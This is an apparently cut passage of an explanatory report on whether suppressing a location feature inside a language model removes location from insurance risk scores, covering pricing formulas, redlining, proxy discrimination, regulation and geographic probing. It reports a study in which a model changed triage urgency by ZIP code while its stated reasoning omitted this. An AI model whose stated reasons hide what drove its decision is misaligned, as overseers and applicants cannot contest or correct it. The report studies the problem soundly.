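# Does suppressing one feature stop a model from using location in insurance decisions?

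## Location in insurance decisions and the idea of steering a model away from it

Feature suppression changes a language model's behaviour by switching off one piece of its internal computation while the model runs. Researchers have proposed such edits for decisions in which a model relies on something it should ignore. Insurance is a hard case. A company that uses a language model to assess risk might find that the scores depend on where applicants live, which it has no approval to use, and suppress the internal feature that seems to represent location. Whether the scores then stop reflecting location depends partly on how facts about houses and people are correlated, and partly on what happens inside the network.

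### Why insurers care where a house stands

An insurer must set a policy's price before it knows what the policy will cost. For a home policy, it estimates the losses it expects over the term, adds expenses and a provision for profit, and adjusts the result for rating factors, which are characteristics of the home and its owner that are associated with higher or lower losses. *U.S. Homeowners Insurance Rate Regulation* (2026), a draft white paper from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of American state regulators, gives examples that include construction type, roof type, a credit-based insurance score and geographical location. Clay tiles resist fire better than architectural shingle, so a house with a clay tile roof usually gets a lower premium than an otherwise identical house with a shingle roof.

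Insurers use location by setting rates for each territory. AAA's *Property Rate Territories* (2002), a page from the motoring club's Missouri home insurance manual, shows how this works. The insurer divides the state into areas according to past losses and gives each area its own rate. It lists the ZIP codes (American postal codes) in each area and does not accept a P.O. box as an address.

Location is strongly linked to loss. The Federal Insurance Office's *Analyses of U.S. Homeowners Insurance Markets, 2018-2022* (2025), from a unit of the US Treasury, sorted about 33,000 ZIP codes into five equal groups by expected annual building damage from perils such as hurricanes, hail and wildfire. Households in the riskiest fifth paid an average of $2,321 a year in premiums, 82 percent more than those in the safest fifth. The average claim was about $24,000 in the riskiest fifth and about $19,000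 in the safest. The NAIC objected that any conclusions from this data set would be "incomplete and misleading", according to Claims Journal's *Treasury’s FIO Releases ‘Flawed’ Homeowners Insurance Report, Industry Says* (2025), so the exact percentages deserve some caution, though premiums and claims would be expected to be higher in riskier areas.

Location affects each peril differently. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (Blier-Wong, 2026) lists slope and vegetation as factors for wildfire, drainage and paved surfaces for water damage, and building layout and tree cover for storms. Flood risk depends on location most obviously, but standard American home policies exclude it, so in the US it matters mainly for separate flood cover. Those policies do cover theft, which varies with local crime. Repair costs also vary by location, since labour and material prices depend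 partly on regional conditions.

Where people live also correlates with their race and income, and lenders and insurers in the United States helped create that pattern. *Beyond Redlining* (Owusu, 2025), an essay for the Society of Actuaries, recounts how the Home Owners' Loan Corporation produced maps in the 1930s that marked Black-majority neighbourhoods as "hazardous" for investment. Redlining came to mean denying whole neighbourhoods affordable loans or insurance because of who lived in them. According to the Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, white residents were leaving the cities for the suburbs by the 1960s, and many insurers refused to write policies in the urban areas they left. Congress passed the Fair Housing Act in 1968, but enforcement against insurers came late. American Family agreed in 1995 to pay over $16 million, and a redlining suit that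 a civil rights group pursued against Nationwide in the 1990s ended in a $17.5 million settlement.

Those settlements appear in a newer study from the same federation. In *REDLINED*, Cornelissen, Heller and colleagues (2026) compared quotes in nearly 33,000 ZIP codes for the same imaginary house, 20 years old, with a replacement value of $350,000 and an owner with average credit. The typical premium was $3,184 in predominantly white areas, $3,684 in Black areas and $4,134 in Hispanic ones. After they controlled for environmental risk, the age and density of housing, and the frequency and size of claims, gaps of 10 percent for Black areas and 11 percent for Hispanic areas remained. The federation campaigns on this issue, and it acknowledges in the methods appendix that the analysis does not prove that racial composition causes the higher prices. Some unmeasured risk could account for part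 of the remaining gaps. Even without a causal link, a model that learns how prices vary by location also learns something about race. Location is linked to income too, since cancellations for nonpayment are most common in the ZIP codes with the lowest median incomes, according to Fed Communities' *How are rising insurance premiums affecting lower-income homeowners?*

### A fact can predict loss and still be off limits

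Actuaries have traditionally called a rate fair if it matches the expected cost of the risk, but *A Practical Guide to Navigating Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Leong, Moncher and Jordan, 2024) tells them that fairness "is for society to decide". Several US states and the European Union forbid car insurers to set rates by gender, even where the data show real differences in losses. Some states likewise bar classification by race or religion.

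An unapproved criterion is any fact about an applicant that the insurer may not use in the decision at hand, whether because of a law, a rate filing or the company's own policy. American insurers file their rates and supporting analysis with state regulators, under rules that differ by state, and must then charge what they filed. An examiner who finds a misapplied factor or an unfiled surcharge can order refunds or impose fines, and according to the NAIC, the state then notifies regulators in the other states where the company does business. Location is usually a lawful rating factor in American home insurance (Cornelissen and colleagues want states to ban ZIP codes and anything smaller), but it can still be unapproved at a particular step in the process.

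In a hypothetical case, a home insurer applies a filed territory rate when it calculates premiums. Separately, a language model gives each application a risk score from 0 to 100, which is supposed to reflect the condition of the building and the applicant's claims history. Applications that score above 70 go to an underwriter, who often declines them. The filing for the score does not mention location. An analyst changes the address on a batch of applications from one district, Parkhill, to another, Millside, and leaves everything else the same. The score rises by eight points on average. The insurer is therefore counting location twice, once in the territory rate and again, without permission, in the risk score.

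An analyst could delete the district column from an ordinary pricing formula, but a language model has no such column. Its input includes the form, the surveyor's remarks and whatever the applicant chose to write, which might mention that the flat is above the old tram depot. Blier-Wong points out that a numerical representation of a text can retain socioeconomic cues the insurer never meant to use. The wording of a claim note can reveal someone's language background, and a photograph taken to assess a roof may show expensive cars in the drive. A permitted fact that carries information about an unapproved one is called a proxy. Building age is an example. An insurer has good reason to consider it, but it can also indicate the district, because whole districts were built in the same decade.

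### Features, and how to switch one off

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them through a series of layers until it produces an output. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Models represent far more concepts than they have numbers, and any one number tends to respond to several unrelated things, so a single number is unlikely to stand for just "Millside" or "leaking roof". Researchers therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of the numbers. A feature is a direction that tends to be active when a certain concept is present.

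The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that rewrites the model's activations as a few active entries from a large learned list and then rebuilds the activations from those entries. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many entries at once, which pushes each entry towards one recognisable topic. In *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), Tatsat and Shater, two analysts at Barclays, used an SAE with 16,384 entries on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. One entry was labelled "names of places or locations". It was among the more important inputs when they trained a simple classifier to predict share-price moves from news headlines, so location features exist and can matter to a financial prediction.

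The labels may be inaccurate. Typically, another AI model writes them after examining the texts on which an entry is most active. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) sets a stricter standard, requiring an interpretable feature's values to correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. A label based on the strongest examples does not guarantee this. In the running case, the analysts find an entry labelled "high-risk districts". It might respond to Millside, but it might also respond to descriptions of burglary anywhere, or fail to respond when an applicant names a street but not the district.

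Steering means changing a model's activations while it runs, in order to change its output. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the common version, which holds one feature at a chosen value and passes the altered activations to the rest of the model. Suppression is steering that sets the feature to zero or its average value. Steering does not change the model's weights, so the insurer can undo it at any time.

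Researchers studying social bias took up the idea early. In the appendix to *Evaluating Feature Steering*, from the AI company Anthropic, Durmus and colleagues (2024) steered a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" and looked at how the model completed a sentence about a nurse. In finance, Tatsat and Shater turned up a credit-risk feature while Gemma-2B rated the tone of company news, and the number of "very positive" items it classified correctly rose from 654 to 953. This is decent evidence that one feature can shift a financial judgement, but weaker evidence for the insurer's plan. One strong push may be enough to move a model towards a topic, whereas stopping it from using that topic requires blocking every path by which it could do so.

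Location may well affect a decision through several features. Place names, postal codes and types of housing could each have their own, in which case an editor would have to treat several directions together as a subspace. To find out what information is left after an edit, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict a fact such as the applicant's district from the activations. Blier-Wong points out, for insurance representations in particular, that a different classifier might recover an attribute that the tested ones missed, and that recovering an attribute does not show that it changes anyone's premium.

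### What can happen after the edit

The eight points in the running case are a paired gap, which is the change in the decision when the same applicant is given a different location and nothing else changes. An insurer can also measure the area gap, which is the difference between the average scores of real applicants from two areas. Suppose people who live in Millside score 14 points higher on average than people who live in Parkhill. This gap need not be zero, since Millside's houses may have older wiring. Now the analysts set the feature "high-risk districts" to zero and run everything again.

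The model may no longer use location in its decisions. The paired gap falls to zero and the area gap falls to six points, all of which come from differences in wiring, roofs and past claims.

Location may also still affect the decision through a remaining route, meaning a path that existed before the edit and that the edit did not touch. If the route starts from the address itself, such as through a separate feature for postal codes, the paired gap shrinks to perhaps three points and the analysts can see that some effect remains. Proxies are harder to detect. The remark about the tram depot stays in the text when the analyst swaps the address, so the paired gap can reach zero while the model still scores the applicant as a Millside resident. The area gap would then still be six points, and the analysts could not tell from that number whether it came from old wiring or from the tram depot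 remark.

In compensation, later layers offset the edit within the same run, so the score hardly moves even though the feature is at zero. Relearning takes longer because it happens through further training. Suppose the insurer trains the edited model on new claims after a bad winter in Millside, and by June the eight points are back. Nobody has to intend this, because using location helps the model fit the new claims.

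Dependence on location can also reappear outside the score. The score may stay level across districts while the written reasons for a refusal differ, or while the model recommends an extra inspection more often for Millside. This has a precedent in insurance that didn't involve a language model. In 2025 the Maryland Insurance Administration found that Erie Insurance had used agent incentives, absent from its state filings, to discourage sales in predominantly Black communities. Anyone who checked only the filed rates would have missed this. A model's stated reasons are also unreliable evidence of what influenced its decision. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) compared identical symptoms under different ZIP codes and found that one of three models reliably changed its urgency rating, though the effect was largely absent from the reasoning it gave. *Hidden in the Reasons*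 (2026), an audit of mortgage decisions by open models, evaluated the reasons separately from the decisions. It also compared four ways of wording the instructions, with inconsistent and sometimes counterproductive results.

These differences have practical consequences for applicants. Suppose an applicant in Millside has a house and claims history that merit a score of 66, but the model adds eight points for location, which puts the score over the threshold for refusal. If the refusal letter gives the roof as the reason, the applicant may pay for a new roof and be refused again, with no way of contesting the real reason. The applicant is no better off if the model merely switches from relying on the address to relying on the tram depot, but the insurer then has a test result that appears to show the model doesn't use location.

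The insurer needs a different fix for each result. If the model can still reach location by another route, the insurer needs a wider edit or less text in the input. If the model relearns to use location, the insurer needs to test it again after every update. If the model compensates for the edit, the edit may be in the wrong layer. But an edit that is too broad could remove what the model uses to recognise damp or fire risk, and regulators require rates to be adequate as well as fair.

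How often each result occurs in insurance is unknown. A search of arXiv and the wider web in early December 2026 found no published experiment that suppresses a location feature in an insurance model. The nearest is Blier-Wong and Kusmenko (2026), *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models*, which changes the text but not the model's internals. They turned French motor policies into short descriptions, used a language model to convert these into numbers, and fitted an ordinary pricing formula to the result. When they sorted 600,000 policies into ten groups using only the numbers, without claims data, the groups differed mainly by vehicle brand and geography, and their average yearly claims per policy ranged from 0.080 to 0.153. Because the descriptions stated the region, this shows how prominent location is in such a representation but does not test whether a model can infer it.

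Their second result matters for anyone who measures a paired gap. Adding a line that gave the policyholder's race raised the predicted claim frequency by 14.6 percent for "White" and 12.8 percent for "Black". The control lines raised it by even more, with a 16.1 percent increase for a favourite colour of blue and 20.9 percent for a height of 175 cm. The pipeline was reacting to any unfamiliar line. An analyst who adds a district to the form and sees the score change therefore learns little unless they also test an irrelevant addition.

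*Beyond the Binary Gender Bias in LLM Evaluated Insurance Claims* (2026) studies gender bias in language models' insurance decisions, but it doesn't edit the models' internals. It warns that an audit using one prompt can miss bias that appears under another. Evidence on internal edits has to come from other fields, chiefly mortgage lending, hiring, admissions and clinical decisions, and mostly concerns race or gender. Mortgage lending is the closest of these to insurance. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) gave several generations of models real loan applications and signalled race either openly or through the borrower's name and location. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. Lenders' and insurers' models do similar work with similar documents, but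 in home insurance location is also a real cause of loss, so a model may be more likely to keep using it.

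## How correlated information replaces a removed factor

Actuaries met this problem long before language models, in ordinary pricing formulas where the unapproved factor has its own column. Deleting that column doesn't remove the factor's influence, because the other columns partly predict it. A formula fitted without the deleted column gives the others extra weight for that reason. The arithmetic can be done by hand, and it also shows one way a feature edit can do better than deletion.

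### Three prices for one policy

Y is the cost of a policy's claims, D is the unapproved criterion, and X is all the facts the insurer may use. E[Y | X] is the average cost among policies with the same X. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) compares three prices that use these quantities.

The best-estimate price is E[Y | X, D]. It uses all the information in X and D, so no other price predicts claims more accurately, and it differs between people because of D.

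The unaware price is E[Y | X], which is what an insurer gets by dropping D and fitting the formula again. It looks innocent until one writes it out as an average:

E[Y | X] = Σ_d E[Y | X, D = d] × P(D = d | X)

The last term is the probability that an applicant belongs to group d, given the rest of the form. Any method that fits claims well from X reproduces this probability without anyone having to calculate it, so the price contains a guess about D even if the insurer never recorded D.

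The discrimination-free price swaps that guess for fixed weights:

Discrimination-free price = Σ_d E[Y | X, D = d] × P*(d)

The weights P*(d) are the same for every applicant and are usually set to each group's share of the whole portfolio. X still affects the price through its own link to claims, but no longer as a proxy for D.

Lindholm and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small invented health portfolio. Women account for 85 percent of the smokers and 30 percent of the non-smokers, and they claim more often than men whether or not they smoke. The unaware claim frequencies are 0.229 for smokers and 0.176 for non-smokers, a difference of 0.053. The discrimination-free frequencies are 0.200 and 0.184, a difference of 0.016. So sex accounts for about 70 percent of the apparent effect of smoking. The discrimination-free prices would cover 110.77 of the 112 claims. The insurer can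 make up the shortfall by raising all prices slightly or by choosing different weights.

Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, give two conditions for a proxy effect. The permitted facts must carry information about D, and expected cost must still depend on D once those facts are known. If either condition fails, the unaware and discrimination-free prices are the same. Location in home insurance easily meets both conditions, because roofs, wiring and building age differ by district, and the district affects storm damage and theft even for identical houses.

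Someone must know D to calculate the discrimination-free price, because the calculation averages over it. This is an obstacle for sex and race. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2026) reports that many European insurers don't collect data on sex. American auditors often have to infer race from surnames and addresses, a practice examined in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026). *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) proposes that a trusted third party hold a deliberately blurred version of the attribute and fit the model. Location is easier for a home insurer because it already knows the address of every home it insures.

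The formula needs an expected cost for every combination of X and D, and some combinations may not exist. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a degree from a girls' college, for which no data on men can exist. If every house with a certain kind of old wiring is in Millside, the insurer has no claims data for such houses in Parkhill. It then has to extrapolate or drop the wiring from the formula.

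### Why a proxy-free price can still differ between groups

The average discrimination-free price usually differs between groups. The formula stops X from acting as a proxy for D, but it still uses X, which may itself differ between groups.

Researchers who study algorithmic fairness commonly use three tests of equality between groups. Statistical parity requires prices to have the same distribution in every group. Equalised odds requires this only among people whose actual claims were the same. Predictive parity requires claims to have the same distribution in every group among people who pay the same price.

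*A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one price fails statistical parity, equalised odds and predictive parity. Of two permitted facts, one sets the expected cost of claims and the other affects only how widely claims scatter around that cost. The protected characteristic has no effect on claims once these facts are known, so there is nothing to proxy, and the best-estimate, unaware and discrimination-free prices are identical. But the protected characteristic has a correlation of 0.1 with the first fact and 0.9 with the second. The correlation of 0.1 is enough to break statistical parity and equalised odds. Predictive parity fails because the price leaves out the scatter, which the protected characteristic helps predict.

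The paper calls the result puzzling and uses it to raise a practical objection. Under statistical parity, an insurer whose customers happened to show that correlation of 0.1 could not use the first fact at all, while a competitor with slightly different customers could. This seems a good argument against treating parity as a test for proxies, but a weaker one against parity as a goal, since a society might want equal average prices for their own sake and accept the distortion.

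Equalizing prices makes them less accurate. Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, study tariffs that sort customers into classes and charge one premium per class. They prove that if everyone pays exactly the price of their own risk, the classes can only be so similar in their mix of protected groups. To make the classes more similar, an insurer has to pool people with different risks, so some of them pay for others.

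The discrimination-free price is the better target for the insurer with the unapproved location factor. In its filing, the insurer promises only that the score reflects the building and the claims history, not that Millside and Parkhill will score the same on average.

### A worked example with two districts

In a hypothetical example, an applicant's score is 2g + h, where g is 1 for an address in Millside and 0 for one in Parkhill, and h is 1 for an old house and 0 for a newer one. Half of the applicants live in Millside. Eighty percent of houses in Millside are old, compared with 20 percent in Parkhill. Suppose the score is accurate, so that a Millside address adds 2 units to expected cost and an old house adds 1.

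Changing the district on an application from Parkhill to Millside, while keeping the house the same, raises the score by 2, which is the paired gap. Real applicants from Millside have an average score of 2.8 (2 for the district and 0.8 for the old houses), and those from Parkhill average 0.2, so the area gap is 2.6.

Now the analysts suppress everything the model computes about g and change nothing else, so the score becomes h. The paired gap is 0, and the area gap falls to 0.6. The remaining gap comes entirely from Millside's older houses.

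The suppressed feature may carry only part of the signal. If it carries 1.2 of the 2.0 units and another feature carries the rest, suppressing it leaves a paired gap of 0.8 and an area gap of 1.4.

Suppose instead that the insurer deletes g and fits a new formula to the same claims. Millside has 80 percent of the old houses and 20 percent of the newer ones, so old houses cost 1 + (2 × 0.8) = 2.6 on average and newer ones cost 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The new formula therefore gives old housing a weight of 2.2, up from 1. The paired gap is 0 because the formula no longer uses the address. The area gap is 2.2 × 0.6 = 1.32. Of this, 0.6 is the effect of old housing itself, as before, and the other 0.72 is the effect of location, which the formula now attributes to the age of the house.

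The refitted formula also puts the charge on the wrong people, even though it is right on average about old houses. Someone with an old house in Parkhill has an expected cost of 1 but gets a score of 2.6. Someone with a newer house in Millside has an expected cost of 2 but gets a score of 0.4.

### Fixed models and refitted ones

The suppressed score did better than the refitted one because suppression doesn't retrain the model. Old housing keeps the weight of 1 that it had when g was available, whereas refitting shifts weight to whatever predicts the missing factor.

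In this example, suppression can produce the discrimination-free price exactly. If the analysts set g to its average value of 0.5, the score becomes h + 1, the same result as averaging the original score over both districts with equal weights. If they set g to zero, the score becomes h. The gaps are the same either way, but setting g to zero lowers the average score from 1.5 to 0.5, so an insurer that keeps its old refusal threshold would refuse far fewer people.

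This match depends on the score being a simple sum. Suppose the insurer refers every application that scores 2 or more to an underwriter. Under the original score, it refers everyone in Millside and nobody in Parkhill. Averaging that decision over the districts would give every applicant a 50 percent chance of referral, whatever the age of the house. If g is set to 0.5 instead, old houses score 2 and newer ones score 1, so the insurer refers all the old houses and none of the newer ones, which means 80 percent of Millside and 20 percent of Parkhill. If g is set to zero, the insurer refers nobody. Many steps in a language model behave more like this threshold than like a sum, so editing one of its features is not guaranteed to match the discrimination-free price.

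A more serious problem is that training may already have put some of location's weight on old housing. The example assumed that the model had separated the two cleanly, but it might not have if, for instance, many training examples left out the district or the training method tends to produce several moderate weights rather than one large one.

Suppose the model had a weight of 1 on g instead of 2. An old house has an 80 percent chance of being in Millside, and a newer one has a 20 percent chance. Because of this 0.6 difference, old housing picks up 0.6 of whatever weight g loses, so its best-fitting weight is 1.6. Before any edit, the paired gap is only 1.0, which makes this model look half as dependent on location as the original. After the analysts suppress g, the paired gap is 0 and the area gap is 1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96, of which 0.36 comes from location.

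| Score | Paired gap | Area gap | Part of area gap due to location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2g + h) | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| All of g suppressed | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1.2 of the 2.0 suppressed | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Weight shared in training (g + 1.6h), then g suppressed | 0 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Refitted without g | 0 | 1.32 | 0.72 |

Three rows of the table have a paired gap of zero, but each has a different amount of location left in the score. The area gap differs between those rows, but an insurer can interpret it only if it knows what old housing costs when the district stays the same. It can estimate this by fitting a formula that includes the district to its claims records. That formula is the best-estimate price again, so the insurer has to include the forbidden factor in its analysis to keep it out of the score.

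The refitted formula's one advantage is accuracy. In the example, its average squared error is 0.64, against 1.0 for the discrimination-free score (excluding random variation in claims that no score could predict). Training a model to predict claims as well as possible therefore pushes it towards the weight of 2.2. This also applies to an edited language model if the insurer later trains it on new claims.

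### How large proxy effects are in real portfolios

Several recent studies have measured these effects in insurers' own data. They remove ethnicity, credit score or sex rather than location, which they usually keep as a permitted input. They therefore show how much information about a removed factor can remain in ordinary rating data, but not how much would remain about location.

The largest effects come from Québec. In *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates*, Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026) studied claims for at-fault damage on about 768,000 insured vehicles and treated the driver's credit score, high or low, as the factor to remove. They define proxy vulnerability as the unaware price minus the discrimination-free price for the same policyholder. In the worked example, it is 0.6 for an old house and −0.6 for a newer one. If an insurer simply dropped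 the credit score, most drivers would gain a little, but a vulnerable minority could pay 15 to 30 percent too much.

Drivers with few years' experience and no property insurance were the most exposed. In the worst-affected segment, which made up 1.6 percent of the portfolio, the median overcharge was $70 and losses averaged $540. No segment's typical discount exceeded $23. Côté and colleagues also mapped the highest proxy vulnerability values by postal area and found concentrations in places such as Montréal-Nord, where immigrants make up 42 percent of residents. An average over the whole portfolio would not show these differences, because proxy vulnerability averages zero across it.

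In the same study, the distance between the two credit groups' premium distributions was 117 for the best-estimate price, 63 for the unaware price and 50 for the discrimination-free price. Dropping the credit score removed a little under half of the distance, and blocking proxies as well removed somewhat more. Much of it remained because drivers with poor credit also differed on permitted factors that predict claims. The worked example has the same pattern, with area gaps of 2.6, 1.32 and 0.6.

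*Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2026) analyses a motor portfolio in which ethnicity had smaller effects. The data cover 165,511 policy-years from around the turn of the century, from an insurer that recorded ethnicity but didn't price on it. Differences between ethnic groups accounted for 8.9 percent of the variation in the best-estimate price, 6.4 percent in the unaware price and 5.3 percent in the discrimination-free price. A second measure expresses the squared distance between a price and the nearest price free of proxy effects as a share of the total variation in prices. It was about 0.3 percent for the unaware price.

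The paper argues that even an effect this small matters, and its breakdown supports that claim. The effect was much stronger for one ethnic group, with a sharp peak among drivers of about 20. That group also had by far the highest claim frequency, 36 percent a year against 23 to 26 percent for the others, so a guess about ethnicity noticeably changed the predicted cost. Of the permitted facts, one rating factor, whose name the insurer kept confidential, stood out for how much it contributed, and its values were distributed quite differently in the most affected group.

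For sex, the effects look weak. Abootalebi and colleagues split the effect of each permitted rating factor into a direct part, through its own link to claims, and a proxy part, through what it suggests about the policyholder's sex. In a European portfolio with eleven rating factors, they changed one factor at a time for 1,000 policyholders. The median effects were 9.6 percent of the average premium for the direct part and 0.24 percent for the proxy part. The rating factors were poor predictors of sex in the first place. Given one man and one woman, a classifier could identify the woman 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

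They also tested a stronger link in a second data set, of motor policies, by redrawing each policyholder's sex at random so that it depended about ten times as steeply on age. The proxy effects grew about tenfold. This is probably the most useful result for the location case, since building type and wording are likely to predict a district far better than those rating factors predicted sex.

Boonen and colleagues reached a more alarming conclusion from the same motor data. Women's average premiums were lower than men's when the model included sex, but higher when it was refitted without sex. They attribute the reversal to the model's use of age as a proxy. That explanation is open to doubt because they report a reversal for their discrimination-free model too, which blocks proxies by construction. Abootalebi and colleagues also found that the unaware and discrimination-free prices for these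 policies were very close. A more likely explanation is that the women in this portfolio had permitted characteristics that raise expected claims, and the lower rate for women had hidden this. Boonen and colleagues do show convincingly that the choice of method matters. Without the sex variable, a flexible model made of many decision trees gave noticeably different premiums to policyholders who were nearly alike, whereas premiums from a traditional formula changed more smoothly.

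In *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026), leaving out race similarly reduced but did not eliminate the difference in average price between racial groups. The remaining proxy effects appeared substantial for Black policyholders and much weaker for the group labeled "Other" in the data, so a single figure for race would not have described either group accurately.

Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, define the goal without reference to proxies. They call a price acceptable if a small proportional change in the protected factor doesn't change it. They look for the smallest adjustment to the insurer's probabilities that achieves this while keeping expected losses, given the permitted facts, at their original level. This criterion resembles a paired gap of zero and has a similar limitation, because those expected losses are the unaware price, which already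 includes the guess about D.

### What Colorado, New York and the European Union forbid

None of these three jurisdictions lists an applicant's district as a protected characteristic. Comparing their rules on the worked example therefore requires treating g as membership of a protected group, such as a racial group in Colorado and New York or one sex in the European Union.

Under Directive 2004/113/EC, insurers in the EU may set prices by sex "neither directly nor indirectly" (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2023, in *Insurance Pricing*). Discrimination is direct if the price depends explicitly on sex, and indirect if an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a disadvantage. An insurer can defend an indirectly discriminatory practice if it serves a legitimate aim. The European Commission's guidelines allow insurers to use a factor that correlates with sex if it predicts risk in its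 own right. The directive let member states make exceptions for sex-based pricing until the EU's Court of Justice struck that option down in 2011, with effect from December 2012.

Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, which became law in 2021, covers outside consumer data and the algorithms that use it. The characteristics it protects include race, religion, sex and disability. An insurer discriminates unfairly under the law if its data or model correlates with a protected characteristic, produces a disproportionately negative outcome for that group, and the negative outcome exceeds a reasonable correlation with losses and costs. In 2023, the state's insurance division published draft testing rules for life insurers. Under these rules, a coefficient that changes between two regression models is evidence of possible unfair discrimination. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) still describes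 the rules as a draft.

New York relies on guidance from its Department of Financial Services, which told insurers in a July 2024 circular letter not to use outside consumer data or AI systems in underwriting or pricing unless they can show that the result is not unfairly discriminatory. Under the letter, an insurer should check for a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group, ask whether there is a legitimate and fair reason for it, and then look for a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the same purpose.

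Zhang and colleagues still described the EU directive and the Colorado act as current law in June 2026. Rules in this area change quickly, especially New York's guidance, which the department can revise without new legislation. The verdicts below are interpretations of the rules' wording, and no court has ruled on a case like this example.

| Score, with g as a protected group | European Union | Colorado | New York |
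|---|---|---|---|
| Original or partly suppressed | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| All of g suppressed | Probably passes | Probably passes | Probably passes |
| Refitted without g | Open to challenge as indirect discrimination | Disputable | Probably fails |

The original score fails in all three places because it uses the protected characteristic directly, and partial suppression only makes the violation smaller. The fully suppressed score still leaves a gap of 0.6 between areas, but the insurer can defend this gap in all three places by showing that old houses cost 1 unit more in every area.

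The rules diverge on the refitted score. In the EU, the insurer can say that it never uses sex and that old housing is a genuine risk factor. Both statements are true, but they don't justify a weight of 2.2 when the factor's own effect is 1. Lindholm and colleagues would call this indirect discrimination under their mathematical definition, though they don't claim that it matches the legal one. In Colorado, the dispute would be over the phrase about a reasonable correlation with losses. Owners of old houses do cost 2.2 units more on average, which supports the insurer's case, but a critic could reasonably object that most of the difference comes from the protected group.

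New York's search for alternatives is the hardest test for the refitted score to pass, because the discrimination-free score is an obvious alternative with less than half the area gap. The insurer would have to argue that it needs the refitted score's extra accuracy. The same questions apply, with smaller numbers, to a score whose weights had already absorbed part of g during training, like the one in the fourth row of the earlier table.

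The home insurer in the running case must first comply with its own filing, which describes a score based on the building and the claims history. Adding 1 unit to the score for old housing fits that description. But if old housing adds 2.2 units, more than half of the increase has nothing to do with the building, and a regulator could reasonably call that an unfiled location factor even though changing the address no longer changes the score.

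## How language models infer a place and use it in decisions

The worked example had one input for the district and one proxy. A real application can reveal the district in a dozen places, and a language model has learned facts about towns, streets and schools from its training text. It may link an applicant to Millside even if that name isn't on the form, and link Millside to low incomes or burglaries that the insurer never mentioned.

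### How an application reveals where someone lives

The postcode is the obvious clue to an applicant's location. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a postcode usually enters as several fragments. The early layers join these into a representation of the whole code. According to earlier work cited in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), facts about a named thing mostly come from the early and middle layers, typically at the position of the name's last token. Later layers can then use those facts when the model produces its score. The name of a street, school or railway station works in the same way, whether it appears in the address box or in a remark about who collects the children.

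Some forms give facts about the area instead, such as its median income or the share of homes that are rented. The model can use these without recognising the place.

A property's description can also reveal a lot about its location. In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026), Chu, Wang and colleagues extracted the parts about location from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London, and trained a separate model to match such text to a point on the map. For 55 percent of the London descriptions, the true location was in the 1 percent of the city that the model ranked highest. Insurance documents probably reveal less, since Airbnb hosts write to advertise the neighbourhood and surveyors write about the building.

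Local wording is harder to spot than place names. An applicant who calls the shared stairwell a "close" is probably in Scotland, but a list of place names would not include that word. Studies of geography inside language models mostly use place names, so it is unclear how much a model infers about location from wording alone.

### Reading a place from the activations

Researchers have mostly used probes to test whether activations contain a location, and the early results were weak. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, tried to recover the coordinates of cities and countries from several small models. All of them held some geographical information, but Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, often beat the models that read words in context, and GPT-2 did worst.

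Larger language models represent location more accurately. Gurnee and Tegmark ran tens of thousands of place names through Meta's Llama-2 models and fitted a linear probe to the activations at the last token of each name. They measured R², the share of the variation in coordinates that the probe explains, on names not used to fit it. For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for places in the United States (including counties, zip codes and colleges) and 0.36 for places in New York City, such as schools, churches and public housing. For the smallest, it was 0.88, 0.80 and 0.22. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) ran similar probes on models of many sizes and found the same pattern in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*. Today's models are far larger than Llama-2, so they can probably locate a school or a street better than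 these figures suggest.

The probe did about as well when the prompt was only the place's name as when it asked for latitude and longitude. An insurer should therefore expect location information to be present whenever a prompt contains a familiar place name, even if the task has nothing to do with geography.

For a risk score, facts about the area matter more than its coordinates. *Revealing economic facts*, by Bank of England researchers Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), compares Llama 3 8B's completions of sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" with the estimates of a linear probe on its activations. The researchers tested the probe on states, countries or regions that were not in its training data. The table gives rank correlations with the true figures, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relationship.

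| Statistic | Probe on activations | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| House prices, UK districts | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Income per person, US counties | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days overdue, US counties | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Burglary rate, EU regions | 0.62 | −0.43 |

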